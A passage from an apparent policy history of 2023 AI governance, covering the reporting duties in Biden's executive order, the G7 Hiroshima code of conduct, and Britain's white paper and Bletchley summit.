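Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the power to bind companies. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to direct industry towards national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of its powers. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and, more controversially, make companies accept contracts. Biden used Title VII, which lets the government collect information.

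Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or had shown an intent to do so. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

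Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The red-team reports were supposed to follow test guidance from NIST, the measurement agency. The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming and companions to two existing frameworks, one on AI risk and one on secure software, and to start an initiative on benchmarks for measuring harmful capabilities. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for a plan to develop tools to test for nuclear, biological, chemical and other dangers. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

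Until NIST's guidance arrived, the order did not clearly oblige developers to do this testing, although Raul and Mushka call it mandatory. The interim wording covers tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had done no tests on biological weapons had no results to send. Developers still had a reason to test, because reporting no results would look bad.

The order also did not require a licence or approval, and nothing in section 4.2 let the Commerce Department stop a training run or refuse a release. A company could report that its new model gave useful help with a biological weapon and then sell the model without breaking the order. The order covered private training but left the decision to release a model to its developer, almost the reverse of China's Measures, which applied only to services offered to the public.

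### The thresholds

The Commerce Department could set its own technical conditions for reporting and was supposed to update them regularly. The order's interim thresholds applied until the department set its own conditions.

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training |
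| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and linked at over 100 gigabits per second |

The general threshold of 10^26 operations was more than 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text, by the usual approximation. The threshold for biological models was presumably lower because they are much smaller than language models but deal directly with the material of pathogens.

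A cluster at the threshold could train a reportable model quite quickly. At full theoretical speed it would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster runs at full speed for long, because its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% of the theoretical maximum, the same run would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

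The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so this cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes at 40% use. A cluster a tenth of the size would not have to be reported, but it could train a model past 10^26 operations in about 290 days, and the developer would still have to report under the model threshold.

A cluster of this size was enormous in 2023. It corresponded to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip at the time, each with a theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. Almost a year later, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still put the model threshold above "all or virtually all models in use", so the order was clearly aimed at future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the order's model threshold,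 a gap that the largest models would cross in about 20 months if their compute kept growing fourfold a year.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Foreign developers can rent computing clusters over the internet, so the order required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, under a different legal authority. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the White House had already used to deal with a declared emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

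The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. If a foreign start-up rented servers from an American cloud company to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the cloud company would have to report the customer's identity and the training run to the department under the order's interim test, which combined the model and cluster thresholds. If the start-up rented the servers through a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to the cloud company, which would pass the report on to the department. A reseller that refused would lose access to the servers.

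The draft would also have made cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and make sure resellers did the same. The order listed the details resellers should keep, including customers' names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a cloud company would have had 30 days to drop a reseller if it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed problems the company had pointed out.

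The bureau had good reason to look at resellers, since attackers could rent servers, use them and quickly move on, and some resellers did not record who their customers were. But some people who commented on an earlier version of the identity checks doubted that they would stop skilled attackers. Others feared that restrictions on particular foreign customers would send business to cloud companies outside the United States. The bureau accepted that its rules would cost money and offered to exempt providers from the identity checks if they followed good security practices. The reporting duty was still a proposal at the end of 2024, so no cloud company had to send such a report.

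### What agencies had done by the end of 2024

The Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to begin requiring reports from developers. On 26 January, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Raul and Mushka wrote in February that, according to the White House, agencies had met every 90-day deadline and nine had submitted assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure.

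The survey was narrower than the continuing reports that the order called for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release dated 9 September, described the survey as a pilot and announced a draft rule for regular reporting. The Federal Register published the draft rule on 11 September 2024, with a month for comments.

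Under the draft, a company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out or planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it had or planned to get a computing cluster above the threshold for clusters. Each notice would have to cover the following six months, so a company that intended to start a run in September would have to report it by 15 April. The bureau would send questions on training, security, model weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to add.

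Officials could therefore learn about a frontier model months before its training began, but they would have to keep the answers confidential. According to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a company that did not comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

The draft also raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, since companies might spread a training run over several sites. It left biological models to a separate survey. A note specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A developer who counted this as one operation could halve its total.

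NIST met its July deadline by publishing the final version of a generative AI companion to its risk framework. On the same day, the US AI safety institute, part of NIST, published draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Those guidelines and the reporting rule were both still drafts at the end of the year. By then the government had obtained information from developers through its survey, but it had no permanent reporting system and no settled test required for every frontier model.

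### The burden on companies and open models

Companies objected mostly to the amount of paperwork. The trade association CCIA (2024) argued that quarterly reports were too frequent for companies and would swamp the bureau with information. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The bureau had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Another association, SIIA (2024), divided this among the 15 companies the bureau thought might qualify, which gives about 333 hours each. That is roughly two months' work for one employee, a small burden for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. SIIA made a better argument in asking the bureau to harmonise its requirements with those of other governments, because the same few companies would have to answer to several regulators.

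The think tank ITIF worried that duties to track ownership and security would discourage contributors to open-source AI projects, where developers publish their models for others to use and change. These contributors often work informally and across borders. In 2024 this concern was largely hypothetical. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them with ample resources. The draft's training threshold applied to the operations in each run, so a volunteer who adapted a published model with a small run would have had nothing to report. The objection would become stronger if computing became cheaper and the department left the thresholds unchanged.

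Others thought the draft did not go far enough. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, for broader reports on red-teaming and safety practices. He also proposed a registry of chips and a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could contact the government. This channel would have addressed a weakness, since the bureau had little way to tell whether a company's account of its own tests was complete.

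### The legal dispute

Critics attacked the order's legal basis from the start. Within days, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) drew attention to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, a 73-year-old national security law. By January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to weaken the order by targeting the act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

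The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the order stretched the act beyond its text and history by using it to gather information and force disclosures. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, made a similar argument at a House hearing in March 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he counted 136 requirements in the order and told lawmakers that the president lacked authority to impose its obligations on private companies. In his view, an act about production did not allow the government to monitor a whole industry for unrelated risks.

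The Commerce Department answered in the draft rule that the act expressly lets the government collect information for studies of the industries that support national defence. Makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the department wanted to know how many companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The bureau had long surveyed other industries in a similar way.

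This is a good answer for most of the questions in the survey. It is less convincing for tests of self-replication, where the department seems to be using its interest in supply as a legal basis for addressing a broader concern about safety. Even there, the two have some connection, because a model that behaved unpredictably would be a poor component for a weapon. Raul and Mushka thought that courts would defer considerably to a president on national security but left open how they would rule on a challenge.

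The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that the order used wartime powers to make the executive a "gatekeeper" when neither Congress nor the industry had agreed on what safe AI meant. "Gatekeeper" overstates the order's effect, since developers did not need permission to release anything. The organisation also doubted that the dangers were realistic, pointing to a $5 million prize for an AI that could match a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

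The complaint about Congress is harder to dismiss, because lawmakers had authorised collecting information about defence industries in general but had never voted on compute thresholds or reports about AI. Using an executive order let Biden act in months, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, but it also let his successor end the arrangement without Congress. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

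## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, May to December 2023

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden issued his executive order, the leaders of the G7 published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, or Hiroshima code, lists 11 actions. Much of its wording comes from the promises American companies made to the White House in July. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan also backed the G7 code, and any developer could adopt it.

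### The spring meetings and the transatlantic draft

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they planned talks on generative AI, with copyright, transparency and disinformation among the possible topics, and accepted that policies for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group called the Hiroshima AI process. RTÉ quoted their aim to "immediately take stock" of generative AI's opportunities and risks.

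Neither meeting tried to harmonise the members' laws. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the legal scholar Hiroki Habuka explained that the obstacle was that the EU and Canada wanted comprehensive, binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. The members agreed that rules should be "risk-based", but Habuka pointed out that they used the term differently. The EU's draft sorted uses of AI into four risk classes in advance. Under NIST's risk framework, an organisation estimates how likely and how serious the harm from each system would be.

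A second project began on 31 May, at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced that the two sides would draft a voluntary code for AI companies. According to Covington's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*, they planned to write non-binding standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters, propose them jointly to the G7 leaders and encourage companies to sign. Vestager wanted something in place before the AI Act, which was still years from taking effect. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the code would be open to "all like-minded countries", and officials expected a draft "within weeks", as reported in The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023).

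The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) was more cautious. The US and EU agreed to add generative AI to their existing joint work on risk management, as a complement to the Hiroshima process, but the statement's section on AI does not mention a code.

The two sides also differed over what the code should contain. Schildkraut and Millar (2024), in *The Illusion of International Consensus*, relay reports that the EU wanted it to follow the requirements of the AI Act and that the United States resisted. Under such a code, American companies would have been expected to meet European requirements before Congress had voted on any of its own. The code had been promised within weeks but took five months, and it came out as a G7 document. It is hard to tell how much of the transatlantic draft survived in it, while the influence of the White House commitments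 is much clearer.

### Japan's aims as chair

Japan had practical reasons for wanting a text that everyone could sign. According to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper on Japanese AI policy, the government recognised that it could not set de facto standards like the United States or drive global standardisation like the EU. It therefore concentrated on interoperability, meaning that a company complying with one country's rules has done most or all of the work of complying with another's. Japan wanted the EU and the United States to agree on core principles, and did not try to change the rules they were writing.

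A voluntary code also suited the way Japan governs AI at home, where ministries issue non-binding guidelines and businesses generally follow them. The same CSIS paper attributes this compliance to Japan's culture of government-industry relations, and warns that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and do not restrain malicious ones. A voluntary code probably achieves less in countries without that culture.

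The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) acknowledges that the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could accept it. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, placed Japan "in the middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulation. He considered it a great achievement that the text contained any specifics.

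### From ten draft principles to eleven

Over the summer, the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI. Its report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), presents the answers as a snapshot of the first half of the year. The digital ministers summarised them in the G7 statement of 7 September 2023. Members' concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. They hoped for higher productivity, more innovation, better health care and help with the climate crisis.

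The ministers attached ten possible principles for developers. None of them covered copyright, although intellectual property was among the members' main concerns. The only mention of privacy was a request to disclose privacy policies. The ministers promised to keep working on both subjects, and the October text has an eleventh item on data, privacy and intellectual property.

The drafters also revised the other ten. The first principle concerned safety measures before deployment in the September version, and the October version extended it to a system's whole life cycle. The drafters added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information. They also made two others more flexible, so that developers should provide watermarks or similar signals "where technically feasible" and adopt international technical standards "where appropriate".

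Governments outside the G7, companies and academics had little time to comment. Access Partnership's *Japan’s plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process* lists a consultation with them in October and a final report in November or December. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* also mentions a survey of stakeholders. The G7 leaders published the principles and the code on 30 October, two days before the British AI safety summit. In their statement that day, they called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

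### The principles, the code and the framework

The process produced three documents with similar names and nearly the same list.

| Document | Date | For whom | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems | 30 October 2023 | Developers | 11 general principles |
| Code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Developers | The same 11 items as actions, with detailed instructions and examples |
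| Guiding principles for all AI actors | 1 December 2023 | Everyone who develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI | The 11 principles where they apply, and a twelfth |

Under the twelfth principle, on responsible use, people and organisations should improve their own understanding of AI and, where appropriate, that of others, and share information about new risks. A hospital that buys a chatbot has no model weights to protect, so several of the first 11 principles have little relevance to it. It can still teach its staff to recognise invented medical advice and report cases to the supplier. The code leaves out this principle, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

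In a statement on 1 December 2023, the G7 digital ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework and listed its four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code and a programme of joint projects. One project, the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, was meant to find and test ideas for countering disinformation. It involved the OECD, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an international public-private body.

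The ministers also adopted a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They planned to seek support from other governments, set up a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code, and propose ways to monitor them. They described the framework as proof that "democracies can act quickly".

### What developers should do before release

The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". It gives foundation models and generative AI as examples but does not define the phrase. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 wanted room to adapt as the technology changed. Without a definition, developers have to decide for themselves whether their systems count. Biden's order, issued the same day, did give them a threshold, 10^26 training operations.

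Most of the 11 actions apply throughout a system's life, but four of them matter most before release.

Action 1 covers testing and is the longest. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. They should document the work and try to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The code names seven kinds of risk:

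- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and society, such as bias or breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights;
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

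This guidance is fairly precise about what to examine and when, but it does not specify any test result that should stop a release. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. The developer should take "appropriate" measures to reduce the risk, so that the system does not pose "unreasonable" risks, but the developer decides what those two words mean.

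Under action 5, developers should adopt and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. Their privacy policies should cover users' prompts and the system's output as well as personal data. Outsiders can easily check whether a policy exists, but the code gives no standard for judging its quality.

Under Action 6, which covers security, developers should assess their cybersecurity risks, protect model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, limit access to the weights and run a programme to detect insider threats. A security auditor could recognise and examine these practices, though they need only be as strong as is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances".

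Action 11, on data, has the softest wording of the four. It only encourages developers to manage the quality of training data, reduce harmful bias and respect privacy and copyright. It suggests privacy-preserving training techniques, or tests and further training to keep a system from disclosing confidential information. It does not settle whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, or whether they should tell authors that they have used it.

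Besides the 11 actions, the code's introduction comes close to prohibiting developers from building or deploying systems in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists, encourage criminal misuse or create substantial risks to people's rights, safety or security. It describes such uses as "not acceptable", wording similar to the EU's category of unacceptable risk. The EU's draft listed the banned practices, but the G7 text has no test for deciding when a risk is substantial.

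### What developers should do at and after release

Action 3 is the easiest to check. Under it, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it up to date. The report should be clear to deployers and users, and should cover safety evaluations, the system's capabilities and important limitations, an assessment of its effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. A missing report would be obvious, although a developer could argue that the release was not significant enough to require one.

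Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and fix what they find. The code suggests keeping records of incidents and paying bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. It sets no deadline for fixes and does not define an incident.

Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports, information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with one another and, where appropriate, with public authorities. The action does not specify which authority should receive the information or how soon a developer should send it. If a model helped someone carry out a cyberattack in Canada, a developer in California would have to decide for itself whether to tell the Canadian government, the US government, its competitors or all of them.

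Under action 7, developers should use watermarks, provenance data or similar methods to help people identify AI-generated content, and should try to provide tools for checking whether their system produced an item. The code also encourages labels or disclaimers that let users know they are dealing with an AI system.

### Research and standards

Actions 8 and 9 are vague. Action 8 calls for research and investment to reduce risks, with examples ranging from protecting children to limiting AI's effect on the climate. Under action 9, developers should give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, health and education, and should support digital literacy. Neither action specifies an amount of money or a share of staff time, so a company with one small project in each field could reasonably claim to be following both.

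Action 10 could have more effect in the long run. Under it, developers should help write international technical standards and use them where appropriate, including for testing, watermarking, cybersecurity and public reporting. These standards could supply the measurements that the code lacks. Schildkraut and Millar thought they might produce technical agreement even while governments disagreed politically. Habuka's earlier CSIS commentary, however, had noted that the G7's spring texts did not connect standards to regulation. A common standard saves a company little work if each country's law requires something different.

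### What the G7 took from the White House

Eight of the code's 11 actions correspond to the eight White House commitments. The other three, on governance policies, technical standards and data, have no close counterpart. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them and extended them beyond the United States. The texts on testing, security and labelling support this.

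| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Changes in the Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming for weapons, cyber capabilities, the effects of tools, self-copying and societal risks | Adds nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to democracy and chain reactions; also asks for mitigation and documentation |
| Security | Limited access to unreleased weights, secure storage, detection of insider threats | Adds algorithms, servers and datasets, and regular reviews of security |
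| Labelling | Watermarks or provenance data for sound and images, with tools for checking | Has no limit to sound and images, but applies only where appropriate and technically feasible; adds notices that users are dealing with AI |

Some passages are nearly identical. Both texts call for an insider threat programme that matches the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both also call for provenance data that identifies the service or model that made an item, but need not identify the user. In the section on testing, the G7 text has organisations "commit" to examining the listed risks. The word is odd in voluntary guidance that no organisation had yet signed, and is probably left over from the American document.

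The Hiroshima code's most important addition is that companies should mitigate any dangerous capability they find, which the White House promise on testing did not require. The G7 also dropped the July text's restriction to models beyond the existing frontier, so a developer could apply the code to GPT-4.

### The clause on jurisdictions

The code's introduction states that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions", which did much to make agreement possible. The September draft was more explicit and mentioned legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination of them.

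Under this clause, the EU could make pre-release testing a legal duty backed by fines, the United States could leave it to companies' voluntary commitments, and both would be consistent with the code. Both probably needed that freedom. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and opponents of binding rules could have cited a G7 text that treated voluntary measures as sufficient. The Biden administration could not promise legislation that only Congress could pass.

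The clause also allows a government to present almost any AI policy as its way of implementing the code. Schildkraut and Millar concluded from it that the G7 agreed on high-level principles but had no consensus on how to regulate even the most advanced AI. They advised companies to prepare for the strictest law in any market they served, or stay out of that market. A developer that followed all 11 actions would still have to check its compliance in each country.

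### Criticism and the case for a bridge

The code set no capability or compute thresholds, no pass marks and no penalties. It also had no monitoring system. The G7 promised to develop one, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. In March 2024, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson argued in CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* that the 11 items were too vague for developers to subscribe to or implement without more detail. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because they supported the process and the Japanese government had funded their report.

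The code was also harder to enforce indirectly than the White House commitments, which had named signatories that the Federal Trade Commission could in principle hold to their promises. The commission might be able to do the same with the Hiroshima code, but only for companies that had publicly endorsed it.

Defenders answered that the code was a bridge in two senses. First, it would serve until regulation was in place, as Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said in Kyoto in October 2023, according to Coinspeaker's *G7 Nations Forge Ahead with AI Code of Conduct*. In the code itself, the G7 asks developers to follow the listed actions while governments work on more lasting rules.

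The code could also serve as a bridge between legal systems. In July 2023, CNAS's *US-EU AI Code of Conduct* (2023) had welcomed the transatlantic project because it could lay a common foundation without encroaching on either side's rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe how such soft law can take effect. A bank that buys a language model might write the code into its contract with the developer, so that a breach would have legal consequences. A court might consult the code when deciding whether a developer had been careless. Governments can also copy its provisions into national rules, which would make those rules more alike. The World Economic Forum (2025) defended the Hiroshima process as an example of a "third way" that relies more on openness than on enforcement.

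There is some evidence for the second kind of bridge. Japan's guidelines for business, published in April 2024, follow the code. Members of the European Parliament told Allen and Adamson that the code had directly inspired parts of the AI Act, and that they hoped a more detailed version could earn companies a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would treat a developer that followed the code as complying with the Act's own code of practice. The evidence of influence on the Act comes from interviews, and the provision that Allen and Adamson quote only requires European officials to take "international approaches" into account. Allen and Adamson also credit the G7's work with shaping Biden's executive order. American influence on the G7 is easier to show, since the White House had published its commitments seven weeks before the G7 ministers listed their draft principles.

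The argument about time is stronger in Europe than in America. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after the code appeared. That month, Schildkraut and Millar advised companies not to expect detailed AI statutes from Congress. For an American developer with no European customers, the code was temporary but had no scheduled replacement.

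## The British white paper and the Bletchley summit, March to November 2023

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in which it judged that it was too early to regulate frontier AI models. On 1 November, two days after the G7 published the Hiroshima code, the government opened an international summit on these models at Bletchley Park. During the year it came to take their risks much more seriously, but it still did not want a law to regulate them.

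### Five principles and no new law

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper of 29 March, fills out the plan of July 2022. It sets out five principles, which build on those of the OECD:

- AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably;
- the people concerned should know enough about how a system is used and how it reaches its decisions;
- systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights;
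- it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life;
- people should be able to challenge harmful decisions.

As before, existing regulators would apply the principles using the powers they already had. The government ruled out a new AI regulator because it expected one to conflict with the others. It also refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It argued that software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is not high-risk just because it is used in critical infrastructure. As an argument against the EU's approach, this is a little unfair, because the Commission's 2021 draft classed only safety components in such infrastructure as high-risk.

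Regulators did not have to follow the principles. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to them later, when Parliament had time, but would drop the plan if the scheme worked without it. The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies, and a regulator could have met it by considering a principle and deciding that its sector needed no action.

The government avoided strict rules mainly because it thought they would burden businesses and be slow to change. Industry strongly supported this approach. However, some regulators worried that they had no legal basis for applying the principles, and the government's research found that many regulators might lack technical expertise.

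More than 130 organisations and individuals had responded to the 2022 plan, and their responses pointed to a need for more coordination, so the government took on several central functions. Officials would monitor whether the scheme worked, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, watch for new developments, educate businesses and the public, and compare British practice with other countries' rules. They would also support a "sandbox", in which several regulators together help a company bring a new product to market.

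Another central function was a register of AI risks across the economy, which was meant to catch risks that individual regulators missed. If officials found a risk that no regulator covered, they would propose a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit. They would also track unlikely but severe risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most intellectual work). But these officials had no powers over companies, so some gaps would remain until Parliament acted.

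### A hiring tool under British law

The government illustrated the scheme with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants from their application forms. If the software learned from past hiring decisions and ranked women lower for engineering jobs, three public bodies could act.

| Body | Main law | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | UK General Data Protection Regulation and Data Protection Act 2018 | Investigate unfair use of personal data or decisions made solely by software, order changes and impose fines |
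| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality Act 2010 | Investigate discrimination and require a plan to end it, but not impose fines |
| Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate | Employment Agencies Act 1973 | Inspect the company and prosecute breaches of the rules for agencies |

A rejected applicant could also bring a discrimination claim before an employment tribunal. She would first have to suspect that the software had treated her unfairly, and the white paper gave her no new rights or ways to seek redress. The government instead wanted the three bodies to write joint guidance on what to tell applicants, how to check for bias and how applicants could challenge a result. A company would not break the law simply by ignoring the guidance, but it could still breach the Equality Act. Under the EU's draft, the provider would have had to assess the tool before selling it.

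If Good AI Recruitment built its tool on a large language model from an American developer, the equality commission and the inspectorate would deal with the recruitment company. The Information Commissioner might question the developer about personal data in its training set, but has no authority over whether the model can help someone write malware.

The government acknowledged this weakness. Language models met its definition of AI, which was based on adaptivity and autonomy, but it thought they were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It also recognised that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. But it considered specific action on these models "premature" and left legal liability unchanged. It argued that giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation, and that giving too much to the businesses that use their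 models could discourage adoption.

Ritchie and colleagues record that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, called the plan "toothless exhortation". He objected that AI development would go unregulated in areas that had no regulator.

The white paper did suggest one measure that would have applied to developers. The government could monitor language models through the compute used to train them, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size, and it asked the public for views on this. Biden's executive order created such a duty in October, but Britain had not done so by the end of the year.

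### The turn to frontier risk

In April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its purpose was at first largely industrial. The government wanted "sovereign capabilities" in the technology and broad adoption of safe and reliable models.

Warnings about advanced AI became more prominent that spring. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. All three had met Sunak that month and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead an international summit on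 governing AI.

Sunak announced a global AI summit in June. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, countries, companies and researchers would agree on measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. The government named Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter calling for a pause, as chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and Donelan. The taskforce turned towards safety research, and the government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

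The government also asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes this as working with companies and encouraging them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October. These were the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, except that Google DeepMind took the place of its parent company. The government released its own paper on frontier AI safety practices the same day. Outsiders could now compare each company's later conduct with its published policy, but the companies had written the policies themselves and were not legally bound by them.

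### The invitation to China

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They represented 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, as well as the EU.

Hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed inviting China to the summit, and Courthouse News reported that the White House did too. Sunak's team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, but did not know whether Beijing would accept. There was a good case for including China in a shared account of the risks, since Chinese companies were also building large models. The case for including it in cooperation on testing was weaker, because testing could involve security secrets. The summit treated the two matters separately.

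Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. He said all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation quoted by Reuters. He offered more dialogue on AI safety and support for an international mechanism for governing AI. He also said AI should always be under human control and people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) emphasises his delegation's request for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance.

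Most of this repeated Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. The remark about equal rights was probably also a reply to American export controls on chips. Wu's call to share AI technologies on open-source terms differed from the approach of the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code, under which developers should protect model weights. The participants debated open models without reaching agreement. Some saw particular dangers in them, while others thought they helped innovation and transparency.

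### What the 28 countries and the EU declared

On the first day, all the governments present endorsed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with narrower systems that could cause similar harm, and it sets no compute threshold. Under this definition, a model equal to GPT-4 counted as frontier AI, whereas the White House commitments of July applied only to models beyond that level.

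The governments' two main concerns were that people might deliberately misuse frontier models and that developers might fail to keep the models under control and in line with human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including by testing them.

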